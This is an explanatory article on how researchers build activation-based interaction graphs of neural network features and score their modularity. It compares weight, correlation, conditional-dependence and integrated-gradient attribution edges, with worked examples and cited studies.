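# Modularity measures for activation-based interaction graphs of neural network features

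## Graphs of weights and graphs of activity

Modularity measures for interaction graphs score how cleanly a trained neural network divides into parts. Researchers first represent the network as a graph. Each point is a piece of the network's internal computation, and the line between two points is weighted by how strongly they interact while the network processes real data. An algorithm then sorts the points into groups, and the score compares the connections inside the groups with those expected by chance. Researchers hope that each group performs its own function.

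### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list, one number per neuron. A neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

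$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The outputs $a_i$, called activations, change with every input. Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds the outputs of an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. A transformer's neurons are in its MLP blocks.

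A neuron is easy to interpret if it represents a single concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards blue-related words when an experimenter increases its activation. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader.

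One reason is superposition, in which a layer carries more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two independent features, each 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ recovers the first feature, and another applied to $-h$ recovers the second. Recovery fails only when both features are active, which has probability $p^2$, because they then cancel to zero. This readout captures $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% when $p$ is 0.01, while the best linear readout captures at most half. So a network with rare features and nonlinear neurons can gain by storing two features in one dimension.

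Polysemantic neurons can also arise when features don't outnumber neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although a 45-degree rotation would align each feature with its own neuron.

A network may divide well in one set of coordinates and badly in another, which matters for anyone drawing a graph. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of them, one that requires responding opposite to a stimulus and one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They scored how far removing one part of a layer hurt only the first task while removing another part hurt only the second. In networks with a smooth nonlinearity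 (tanh), dividing up the neurons scored 0.00. A learned rotation raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. The researchers chose the two tasks in advance and trained the map to separate them, so the result shows that separable parts can exist even when dividing up the neurons doesn't reveal them. It leaves open the harder question of whether an algorithm could find such parts without being told which tasks to separate.

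This is why researchers moved from neurons to features. Barez and colleagues define a feature by a concept that it both predicts and influences. A looser definition is enough for building graphs. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, or a learned unit, that we treat as a single variable of the computation, whether or not anyone can name it. The value of a direction on a given input is the projection of the activations onto that direction.

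The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries into a much longer list $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, called latents, most of which are zero. A decoder multiplies each latent by its own dictionary direction and adds the results to reconstruct $x$. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the amount of nonzero activity in $f(x)$, and a setting fixes the trade-off between them.

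Using SAE latents as nodes calls for caution for two reasons. First, a latent's scale is partly a convention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that lengthening a dictionary direction and shrinking its latent by the same factor leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Second, a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the dictionary matches the network's own variables. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well while splitting one feature into several latents, and that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points perform nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

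### Graphs and modules

A graph consists of nodes and edges. Here the nodes are neurons or features, and each edge has a number, the edge weight, that represents the strength of the connection. Whoever builds the graph chooses what the edge weight measures, so it need not be a network weight, which is a parameter of the network. A module, also called a community, is a group of nodes that an algorithm has put together, usually because the edges inside the group are strong and those leaving it are weak.

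That definition doesn't cover what a module does. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity, where connections are dense within groups and sparser between them, from functional modularity, where components are somewhat independent and specialised. Researchers mostly want to find functional modules, but clustering algorithms find structural ones.

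Researchers want modularity because people could understand a modular network part by part. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) give this motive in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, where they suggest that an analyst could inspect each module and combine the findings into an account of the whole network. Much interpretability research instead looks for circuits, subgraphs that produce a particular behaviour, which requires the researcher to choose the behaviour first. Clustering doesn't require that choice, so it could in principle find parts that nobody thought to look for.

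There is also a theoretical argument that trained networks should be modular. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that many different parameter settings compute the same function. They call each way of changing the parameters without changing the output a free direction. If two parts of a network do not interact, moving along a free direction in one part does not affect the free directions in the other, so the network keeps the free directions of both. If the parts do interact, some of those directions can disappear. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models with redundant parameters, predicts that training favours solutions with more free directions, and so, other things being equal, modular ones. Bushnaq and colleagues offer this argument as a heuristic and concede that non-modular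 solutions might be far more numerous, so experiments are needed to test whether training favours modular networks in practice.

### Reading the graph from the weights

The most direct way to build the graph is from the network's parameters. In the weight graph of Filan and colleagues, every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has a weight equal to the absolute value of the network weight between them. The graph omits biases and can be built without running the network on data.

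To find groups they used spectral clustering with 12 clusters. The method computes the 12 lowest eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the edge weights (the normalised graph Laplacian), uses them to give each neuron 12 coordinates, and groups neurons that lie near each other in that space. The measure of success was the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\text{edge weight leaving group } i}{\text{total edge weight attached to nodes in group } i}$$

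A low n-cut means that the network divides well into groups. Suppose we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its nodes with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The n-cut divided by 12, the number of groups, is the chance that this edge leads out of the group.

Any uneven set of weights will cluster a little, so Filan and colleagues compared each small trained network with 50 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. A lower n-cut means stronger clustering. The five handwritten-digit networks trained with dropout (randomly switching neurons off during training) and then pruned of 90% of their weights had a mean n-cut of 8.35. Their shuffled copies averaged 9.25, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its copies. Six large image classifiers each had a lower n-cut than at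 least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

Learning appears to make networks more clusterable than their shuffles. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, were no more clusterable than their shuffles, but all ten networks that memorised a smaller set of such images were more clusterable. Tasks that invite parallel computation also strengthened the effect. When the input was two digits side by side and the answer depended on their sum, networks stood out from their shuffles far more than when both halves showed the same digit.

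The division is weak in absolute terms. An n-cut of 8.35 means that about 70% of the edge weight attached to a typical group leads out of it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies and about 86% in an untrained network. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work that used four clusters, described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks trained on ordinary digit or clothing images was more clusterable than its shuffled copies, and some networks trained with a penalty on the absolute size of their weights were much less clusterable than their shuffled copies.

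Weight graphs are still in use. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) counts modules by finding the largest gap between successive eigenvalues of the Laplacian of the learned connections.

### Why weights can mislead

If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation becomes ten times larger, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel this exactly. The network computes the same function on every input, but its weight graph changes a great deal. Suppose the neuron's incoming edges from group A and its outgoing edges to group B each had a total weight of 1, so that it belonged equally to both groups. After the rescaling, the totals are 10 and 0.1, and a clustering algorithm would tend to put the neuron with A. With the opposite rescaling, it would tend to put the neuron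 with B.

Filan and colleagues knew of this. In a separate experiment, they trained networks to have a low n-cut. They expected training to lower the n-cut by rescaling neurons, which would not make a network more modular "in any real sense", so they reset the size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights after every training step. They did not do this for ordinary networks, so those graphs still depend on the scale at which training left each ReLU neuron.

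Weights can also be rescaled this way in networks that don't use ReLU. The MLP blocks of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, multiply two transformations of the input together, one of which is linear. Scaling the linear one up and the outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the block's output unchanged.

A second problem is that a large weight may have no effect, because its input is always zero. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in every picture, the weights leading out of it don't affect the outputs on that data, however large they are. Bushnaq and colleagues generalise this from single neurons to directions in activation space. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, and we add 100 to the weight from the first to some later neuron and subtract 100 from the weight from the second to that same neuron. The two changes cancel, but the weight graph now has two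 very strong edges. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, pushes such weights towards zero, so the problem should be milder in networks trained that way.

### Reading the graph from activity

An interaction graph takes its edge weights from the network's behaviour on data. The two broad kinds of edge are co-activity edges, which measure how far two nodes are active together or vary together, and attribution edges, which estimate how much one node contributes to the value of another. Either kind can be defined so that the factor of 10 has no effect, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale and rescaling leaves the product of an activation and its outgoing weight unchanged. The twin neurons also require a change of nodes, because each neuron sends a large signal forward and the two signals cancel only when added. If the sum and the difference of the pair are used as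 features instead, the difference drops out. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose changing coordinates before drawing the graph.

A drawback of interaction graphs is that they depend on the dataset as well as the network. Different data may give different edges and modules, whereas a weight graph stays the same.

Researchers test whether a module does anything by ablation. They remove a node, an edge or a whole module, usually by setting it to zero, and measure what changes. If removing a module impairs one capability and leaves the others largely intact, the module performs a separable function.

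Ablation also allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of graph. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the neurons of several image classifiers twice, once by absolute weights and once by squared rank correlations between activations. They removed each group, one layer at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Both graphs produced more highly damaging groups than expected by chance, and neither was clearly better. Weight graphs do have mathematical defects, but these did not visibly worsen the results in these networks, which weakens the case against using weights.

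The same experiments show that a group can be important to the network without performing a separable function. Hod and colleagues also tested whether removing a group hurt some image classes much more than others. In almost every condition, the damage was no more selective than when they removed random groups, and it was often less selective.

Researchers have since applied interaction graphs to language models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports thousands of neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B. Evaluating any such result requires checking how the researchers made the graph, since the choice of nodes, edges and cut-offs can create or erase modules. It also requires checking whether the modules they found correspond to separable functions.

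## Edges from correlation and co-occurrence

The simplest way to get edges from activity is to measure how closely two features rise and fall together over a dataset. The researcher runs the network on the dataset, records the value of every feature on every input, and computes a measure of association for each pair of features. The results form a square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of the edge between features $i$ and $j$. Clustering algorithms take only this matrix as input, so the clusters they find depend on which kinds of association the measure detects.

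Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, built an early graph of this kind from image classifiers. For each image class, they took the 50 neurons in a layer with the highest average activation and weighted the edge between each pair by the share of the class's images on which both neurons exceeded their own averages. They then summed the edge weights over classes. The modularity score tended to rise with training accuracy. However, edges can only join neurons selected for the same class, so the graph has one dense block per class by construction, and the score will rise if the classes come to share fewer neurons.

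Language models make the matrix much larger. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with 24,576 latents for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Comparing every latent with every latent in the next layer gives more than six billion pairs. The researchers could not store all the activations, about 3 trillion numbers, so they processed the text in batches of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept only running totals, such as sums and sums of squares.

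Most of these pairs rarely fire together. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% did so in 10 million. A correlation based on ten shared firings may well be due to chance. Balcells and colleagues chose 10 million tokens after finding that using 100 million changed the correlations by only 0.00019 on average. But nearly all the values in that average are close to zero, so the small average change is weak evidence that the strong edges are stable.

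### Which measures suit sparse features

The Pearson correlation between features $i$ and $j$, with values $x_{it}$ and $x_{jt}$ on token $t$, is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (x_{it}-\bar x_i)(x_{jt}-\bar x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_{it}-\bar x_i)^2\,\sum_t (x_{jt}-\bar x_j)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and works well for neurons whose activations vary continuously. An SAE latent is zero on almost every token, so a few tokens with large values can determine the correlation. Many researchers therefore record only whether a latent fires, which requires a cut-off. Because the largest activation varies widely between latents, Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as firing when it reached 20% of its own maximum.

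Each pair then reduces to four counts: the tokens on which both features fire ($n_{11}$), only the first fires ($n_{10}$), only the second fires ($n_{01}$) and neither fires ($n_{00}$). The Jaccard index is the share of tokens with at least one firing on which both fire:

$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}$$

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the two firing records, written as zeros and ones:

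$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

Two other measures are useful for comparison. Simple matching is the share of all tokens on which the features agree, and the overlap coefficient divides $n_{11}$ by the number of firings of the rarer feature. Here are all four for some invented pairs, each observed over 10,000 tokens:

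| Pair | Matching | Jaccard | Overlap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and unrelated: 100 firings each, 1 shared | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Rare and related: 100 firings each, 50 shared | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Frequent and unrelated: 5,000 firings each, 2,500 shared | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nested: 1,000 and 10 firings, 10 shared | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Simple matching is unsuitable for sparse features because it counts joint inactivity as agreement. The Jaccard index ignores joint inactivity but doesn't correct for chance, so it gives the same 0.33 to a related rare pair and an unrelated frequent pair. Phi separates those two pairs, which makes it the safer default for a dictionary that mixes rare and frequent features. However, phi understates the relationship in the nested pair. The rarer feature never fires without the other, but phi is only 0.09 because their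 frequencies differ so much.

Nested pairs are common in SAEs. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on vectors that represent abstracts of scientific papers, and divided each pair's shared firings by the total firings of one feature. This measure is asymmetric, so it can identify a narrow "child" feature that depends on a broad "parent". In the families they found, children fired with their parent but seldom with each other. In their smallest astronomy SAE, parent and child fired together about 11 times as often as two children did (the median over families). For computer science, the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5.

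Phi is also a weak measure of mutual exclusion between rare features. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens and never together, their phi is only −0.01, close to the value of 0 for unrelated features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such pairs can matter. A concept with a continuous range of values, such as temperature, can lie along a curve in activation space, and an SAE may cover the curve with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. Because these latents rarely fire together, a graph that keeps only positive co-firing tends to separate them even though they belong to one concept.

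*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses normalised mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing whether one latent fired tells you about the other:

$$\frac{H_i+H_j-H_{ij}}{\sqrt{H_iH_j}}$$

Here $H_i$ and $H_j$ are the entropies of the two firing records, which measure how unpredictable each one is, and $H_{ij}$ is their joint entropy. Like phi, the measure is zero for unrelated features whatever their frequencies. It has no sign, so an edge can mean that two features fire together either more or less often than chance predicts. *Anatomy of Post-Training* reports 814 clusters of latents from a graph with these edges.

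### Co-occurrence compared with geometry

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents that fire together also have similar dictionary directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded the activations of an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both exceeded an activation of 1 somewhere in the same 256-token block. They tried five measures of association, including the four in the table above, and applied spectral clustering to the matrix each one produced.

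With phi and two clusters, the latents divided into one group active on code and mathematics and another active on English text. With three clusters, the English group mostly split into latents active on short messages and dialogue and latents active on long scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared under every co-occurrence measure.

To compare these groups with geometry, the researchers clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction. Phi gave the best match on both tests, with agreement 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled cluster labels and classifier accuracy 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

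Those figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the size of the agreement, since with 16,000 latents even a modest match would be many standard deviations from zero. Some agreement is also expected, because latents with similar directions will often respond to similar activations. Because co-occurrence is counted over whole blocks, two latents can share a strong edge without ever firing on the same token, if they belong to the same kind of document. The groups seem to correspond to topics of text, and Li and colleagues did not remove any of them to test whether the model needed them for a particular task.

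### Similar causes and similar effects

A co-activity edge connects features that respond to the same inputs, but those features may not go on to do the same thing in the network. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) tested whether they do, using small classifiers of handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The researchers trained 270 networks, nine for each of 30 settings that varied the kind and strength of regularisation, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy.

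They measured the similarity of two neurons in the same layer in four ways. Two are "upstream" measures, concerned with what drives the neurons:

- the absolute covariance of their activations over the test images;
- input sensitivity, which is high if changes to the same pixels move both neurons.

The other two are "downstream" measures, concerned with what the neurons affect:

- output sensitivity, which is high if the two neurons push the network's outputs in similar (or exactly opposite) directions;
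- the average second derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to both activations, $\left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \partial^2 L/\partial h_i\,\partial h_j\right|$ over $K$ images, which is high if the effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the other.

Each measure also had a normalised version, making eight in all. For each of the eight, the researchers searched for the grouping of a layer's neurons with the highest modularity score.

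They had predicted that all the measures would produce broadly similar groupings of neurons. Instead, the upstream measures mostly produced groupings similar to each other, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. Much of the similarity among downstream groupings was already present in untrained networks, while the similarity among upstream groupings appeared only with training. Training slightly narrowed the gap between the two families. These are very small networks on an easy task, and digit recognition may not have a modular solution at all. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a cluster of correlated neurons has a common effect.

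In the same experiments, networks trained with dropout scored high on modularity without containing anything most people would call a module. Dropout raised the score more than any other form of regularisation did, especially under the upstream measures, but barely changed the number of groups. Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. Their explanation is that dropout makes the neurons within a group behave like near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off.

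Copies matter in language models as well, because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. Balcells and colleagues found latents for panic and fear in each of the first six layers of GPT-2 small, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 from one layer to the next. The simpler communities in their graph were often such chains, with one latent per layer. Such a community is real, but it shows only that the network kept information, not how the network used it.

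*PolySAE* (2026) offers some further evidence that firing together differs from acting together. It adds terms for pairs of latents to an SAE's decoder, so a pair can contribute something that neither latent contributes alone. The learned strengths of these terms had almost no correlation with how often the latents fired together ($r = 0.06$), whereas the covariance between latents in an ordinary SAE followed the co-firing counts closely ($r = 0.82$). However, the learned strengths describe how latents combine to reconstruct an activation vector, not how later layers use it.

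### A common cause

Even if we only want to know which features influence each other, correlation gives too many edges. Suppose feature A fires on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens. Whenever A fires, it makes B fire with probability one half and, independently, C with probability one half. B and C never fire otherwise, and neither influences the other.

B and C then each fire on about 500 tokens and fire together on about 250, compared with the 25 expected if they were independent. Their phi coefficient is 0.47, so almost any graph would include an edge between them. A has a phi of 0.69 with each of them, so the three features would form a tight triangle in the graph given to a clustering algorithm.

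Partial correlation corrects this by asking whether B and C are still related once we account for A. In practice, we predict B from A by linear regression, do the same for C, and correlate the errors of the two predictions. With three variables this comes to

$$r_{BC\cdot A} = \frac{r_{BC}-r_{AB}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}}$$

The numerator is $0.474 - 0.688^2$, which is zero up to rounding, so the edge between B and C disappears. This happens because, among the 1,000 tokens on which A fires, B and C each fire on half and both fire on a quarter, as two unrelated features would. The edges from A to B and from A to C survive.

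With many features, the partial correlation of $i$ and $j$ given all the others comes from the inverse $\Theta$ of the covariance matrix:

$$r_{ij\cdot\text{rest}} = -\frac{\Theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\,\Theta_{jj}}}$$

A survey by Shrivastava and Chajewska describes the edges of such graphs as showing direct dependence. If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, a zero in $\Theta$ means that the two variables are independent given all the others. SAE latents are mostly zero, so their distribution is far from normal. Bhalla and colleagues instead record only whether each latent fires and fit an Ising model to these binary values. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling $J_{ij}$ and sets the probability of a firing pattern $s$ proportional to $\exp(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j)$. The coupling is the counterpart of a partial correlation for binary data. On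 synthetic data where it was known which latents belonged to the same curve, the couplings recovered the groups.

### Conditional dependence between SAE features

Inverting the covariance matrix is impractical for a large SAE, and impossible if there are fewer samples than latents. The usual way round this is nodewise LASSO, which *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* introduced under the name of neighbourhood selection. It predicts each feature $j$ from all the others, with a penalty on the coefficients:

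$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(x_{jt}-\sum_{k\neq j}\beta_{jk}x_{kt}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{k\neq j}|\beta_{jk}|$$

The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients become the neighbours of $j$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser graph.

The forum post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* applies this to GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The largest test used an SAE with 131,000 latents on layer 10 of the 27-billion-parameter model, with text from the web corpus FineWeb. For each latent, the procedure first keeps the most strongly correlated latents as candidate neighbours. It then runs the LASSO for every latent and keeps an edge between two latents only if the LASSO for each one selects the other. The author repeated this on 30 random samples of text, each with a control in which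 every latent's values were shuffled separately. Shuffling preserves how often a latent fires but destroys its relations with the rest.

204,609 edges appeared in at least one sample, compared with about 196,000 expected from the shuffled control data, so a single appearance is very weak evidence of a real edge. About 57,000 edges appeared in at least two samples, compared with about 2,000 expected by chance. Only 302 edges appeared in all 30 samples.

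The author inspected those 302 edges, which join 227 latents, by hand, and set aside many of the smallest groups because they were pairs or handfuls of near-duplicate latents. Several groups of five to nine latents looked coherent, including one for possessive pronouns, one for forms of "to be" and one for negations. The largest connected piece, with 98 latents, was messier. Community detection divided it into groups that often contained a latent that didn't fit the theme. Other groups were catch-alls for technical jargon, legal language, code, formatting and proper names, and many of the small communities made no sense to the author. The most stable edges therefore mostly recover grammar, and stability didn't guarantee a meaningful module.

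The author acknowledges that the screening step is another weakness. The LASSO can only account for features that pass the screen, so if the screen drops A from the candidates for B and C, the false edge between them comes back. Conversely, if an SAE has two latents that nearly duplicate A, each makes the other redundant for predicting B, and a genuine edge can weaken or vanish.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, also from 2026, applies a similar estimator to GemmaScope SAEs with two corpora. The graphs were sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods linked features with related meanings. Neither raw correlation nor the similarity of dictionary directions explained the graphs well, which suggests that conditioning changes the edges and is worth the extra computation.

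### What partial correlation cannot fix

Partial correlation removes the effect of A only if A is in the data. If the graph leaves A out, the edge between B and C keeps its full 0.47. If A is measured poorly, partial correlation removes only part of its effect. For example, if the SAE's latent for A misses a random fifth of the tokens on which A is present, the partial correlation between B and C is about 0.16 instead of zero. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly and may lack some of the network's variables, so we should expect many leftover edges of this kind.

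The problem is especially serious for single-layer graphs. Features in the same layer are computed from the same activations and don't affect each other at a given token, so an edge between two of them can't represent direct influence. It has to come from something earlier in the network or in the text, or from how the SAE divides up the activations.

Conditioning can also create edges. Let B and C be unrelated features with variance 1, and let a later feature D be their sum plus independent noise of variance 1. The ordinary correlation of B and C is zero, but their partial correlation given D is −0.5, because for a fixed value of D, a higher B tends to go with a lower C. When a graph spans several layers and conditions each pair on all other features, many of those features will be downstream of the pair, as D is here.

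The symmetric measures don't give edges a direction. In a graph across layers, the order of the layers determines the direction of any influence, but not whether there is any. When Balcells and colleagues set earlier latents to zero, the effect on later latents correlated only weakly with the Pearson correlation between them.

Finally, correlations can depend heavily on the dataset. In the example above, B and C have a phi of 0.47 over all 10,000 tokens. On a corpus containing only text on which A fires, their phi would be zero, although the network is the same. In real models, *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* found that the graphs for FineWeb and for WMDP-bio, a corpus of specialised biology text, shared some of their organisation, but each also had structure specific to its corpus. A module that appears on only one corpus may reflect the corpus's subject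 matter more than how the network divides its computation.

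## Edges from attribution

Researchers estimate how much a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later layer by calculating how the later feature responds to the earlier one. They calculate this from the function the network computes between the two layers. Every attribution edge therefore has a direction, and two features in the same layer that merely share a cause get no edge.

This function is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, which makes interaction strength difficult to measure. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said in its short post *Interpretability* that it wanted a measure that would not fail on simple counterexamples. It settled on integrated gradients.

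### Integrated gradients

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, built whole interaction graphs this way. Let $f(x)$ be the list of feature values in one layer on input $x$, and let $F$ be the function that turns them into the values of the next layer. The contribution of feature $j$ to feature $i$ in the next layer is

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z=\alpha f(x)} d\alpha$$

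The derivative is the rate at which the target $i$ changes with feature $j$. The formula evaluates it at $z=\alpha f(x)$, where every feature in the layer is scaled by $\alpha$. The integral averages this rate along a straight path from all features at zero ($\alpha=0$) to their actual values ($\alpha=1$), and multiplying the average by $f_j(x)$ gives feature $j$'s contribution to the target.

The path matters when the target saturates. Suppose the target equals the source up to a value of 1 and then stays at 1. If the source is 3, the derivative at that point is zero, which suggests that the source has no influence. Along the path from 0 to 3, the derivative is 1 for the first third and 0 afterwards, so the source's contribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the target's full value.

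More generally, if a layer of zeros produces zeros in the next layer, the contributions to a target add up to its value. Biases would break this condition, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat each bias as a weight from an extra feature that always equals 1. In a ReLU layer, this also removes the need for the integral. Scaling all the inputs, including the constant one, by $\alpha$ doesn't change the sign of a neuron's total input, so the neuron stays either on or off along the whole path. The contribution is then the gradient times the activation. Bushnaq and colleagues found this is also a good approximation for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The study of neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B also uses gradient-times-activation scores.

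The analyst chooses the starting point of the path, called the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines how much that choice matters in image classifiers. Zero is a natural baseline for an SAE latent, which is zero when its concept is absent, but it is harder to justify for a direction whose values vary around another number.

### Averaging over inputs and positions

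The contribution differs from input to input, but a graph needs one number per edge. Bushnaq and colleagues use the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared contribution, so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel. If a feature adds 1 to its target on half the inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half, the edge is 1, whereas a plain average would make it 0.

The root mean square discards the sign, so an edge no longer indicates whether the source raises or lowers the target. It also gives more weight to rare, large contributions than an average of absolute values would. A feature that contributes 10 on 1% of inputs and nothing otherwise gets the same edge as a feature that contributes 1 on every input. When features are sparse, the choice of average therefore affects which connections the graph emphasises. Bushnaq and colleagues leave other averages to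 future work.

In a transformer, a feature has a separate value at each token position, and attention allows its value at one position to affect targets at later ones. With $A_{is,jt}(x)$ for the contribution of feature $j$ at position $t$ to feature $i$ at position $s$, the edge is

$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|\,T}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_{is,jt}(x)\Big)^2}$$

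where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $T$ the number of positions. The sum over source positions comes before the squaring and the average over target positions after it. Some cancellation therefore remains: if a feature adds 2 to a target from one word and subtracts 2 from another, its total contribution to that target is zero.

Computing the edge weights directly requires gradients for every pair of positions. Bushnaq and colleagues instead give each target position a random sign, add up the signed contributions and square the total. Squaring also produces products of contributions from different positions, but these are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average out over the dataset. One random set of signs per input was usually enough.

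### The units of the target

Edges computed with integrated gradients don't depend on the scale of the source, but they still depend on the scale of the target. If we again make a ReLU neuron's activation ten times larger and shrink its outgoing weights to compensate, its outgoing edges stay the same, but its incoming edges become ten times larger because they add up to its activation. This partly brings back the distortion found in weight graphs.

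We could divide every target by its standard deviation, but then a feature that later layers ignore would receive as much total edge weight as one they depend on. The local interaction basis (LIB) instead measures each feature by its effect on the next layer. It is a change of coordinates for the activations, and Bushnaq and colleagues construct it in four steps:

1. **Principal components.** Subtract the mean activations and rotate to directions that are uncorrelated over the dataset. Drop any direction with almost no variance, such as the difference between two neurons that always have equal activations.
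2. **Whitening.** Divide each remaining direction by its standard deviation. All directions now have variance 1, and they keep it under any further rotation, so the next step is free to choose the rotation that best suits the next layer.
3. **Singular vectors of the Jacobian.** On every input, compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij}(x)$ of each feature $i$ in the next layer with respect to each whitened direction $j$. Stack these matrices over the dataset and rotate to the right singular vectors of the stack, which are the eigenvectors of
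$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x}\sum_i J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ij'}(x)$$
 Drop directions with eigenvalues near zero, because the next layer doesn't respond to them.
4. **Rescaling.** Multiply each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$.

Moving one standard deviation along direction $j$ changes the next layer by about $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, where $\lambda_j$ is the eigenvalue for that direction, so after the last step a one-unit change in any feature changes the next layer by about one unit. The procedure works backwards from the final layer, where it applies only the centring and rotation. Each layer's units therefore depend on those of the layer after it, and ultimately on the network's output.

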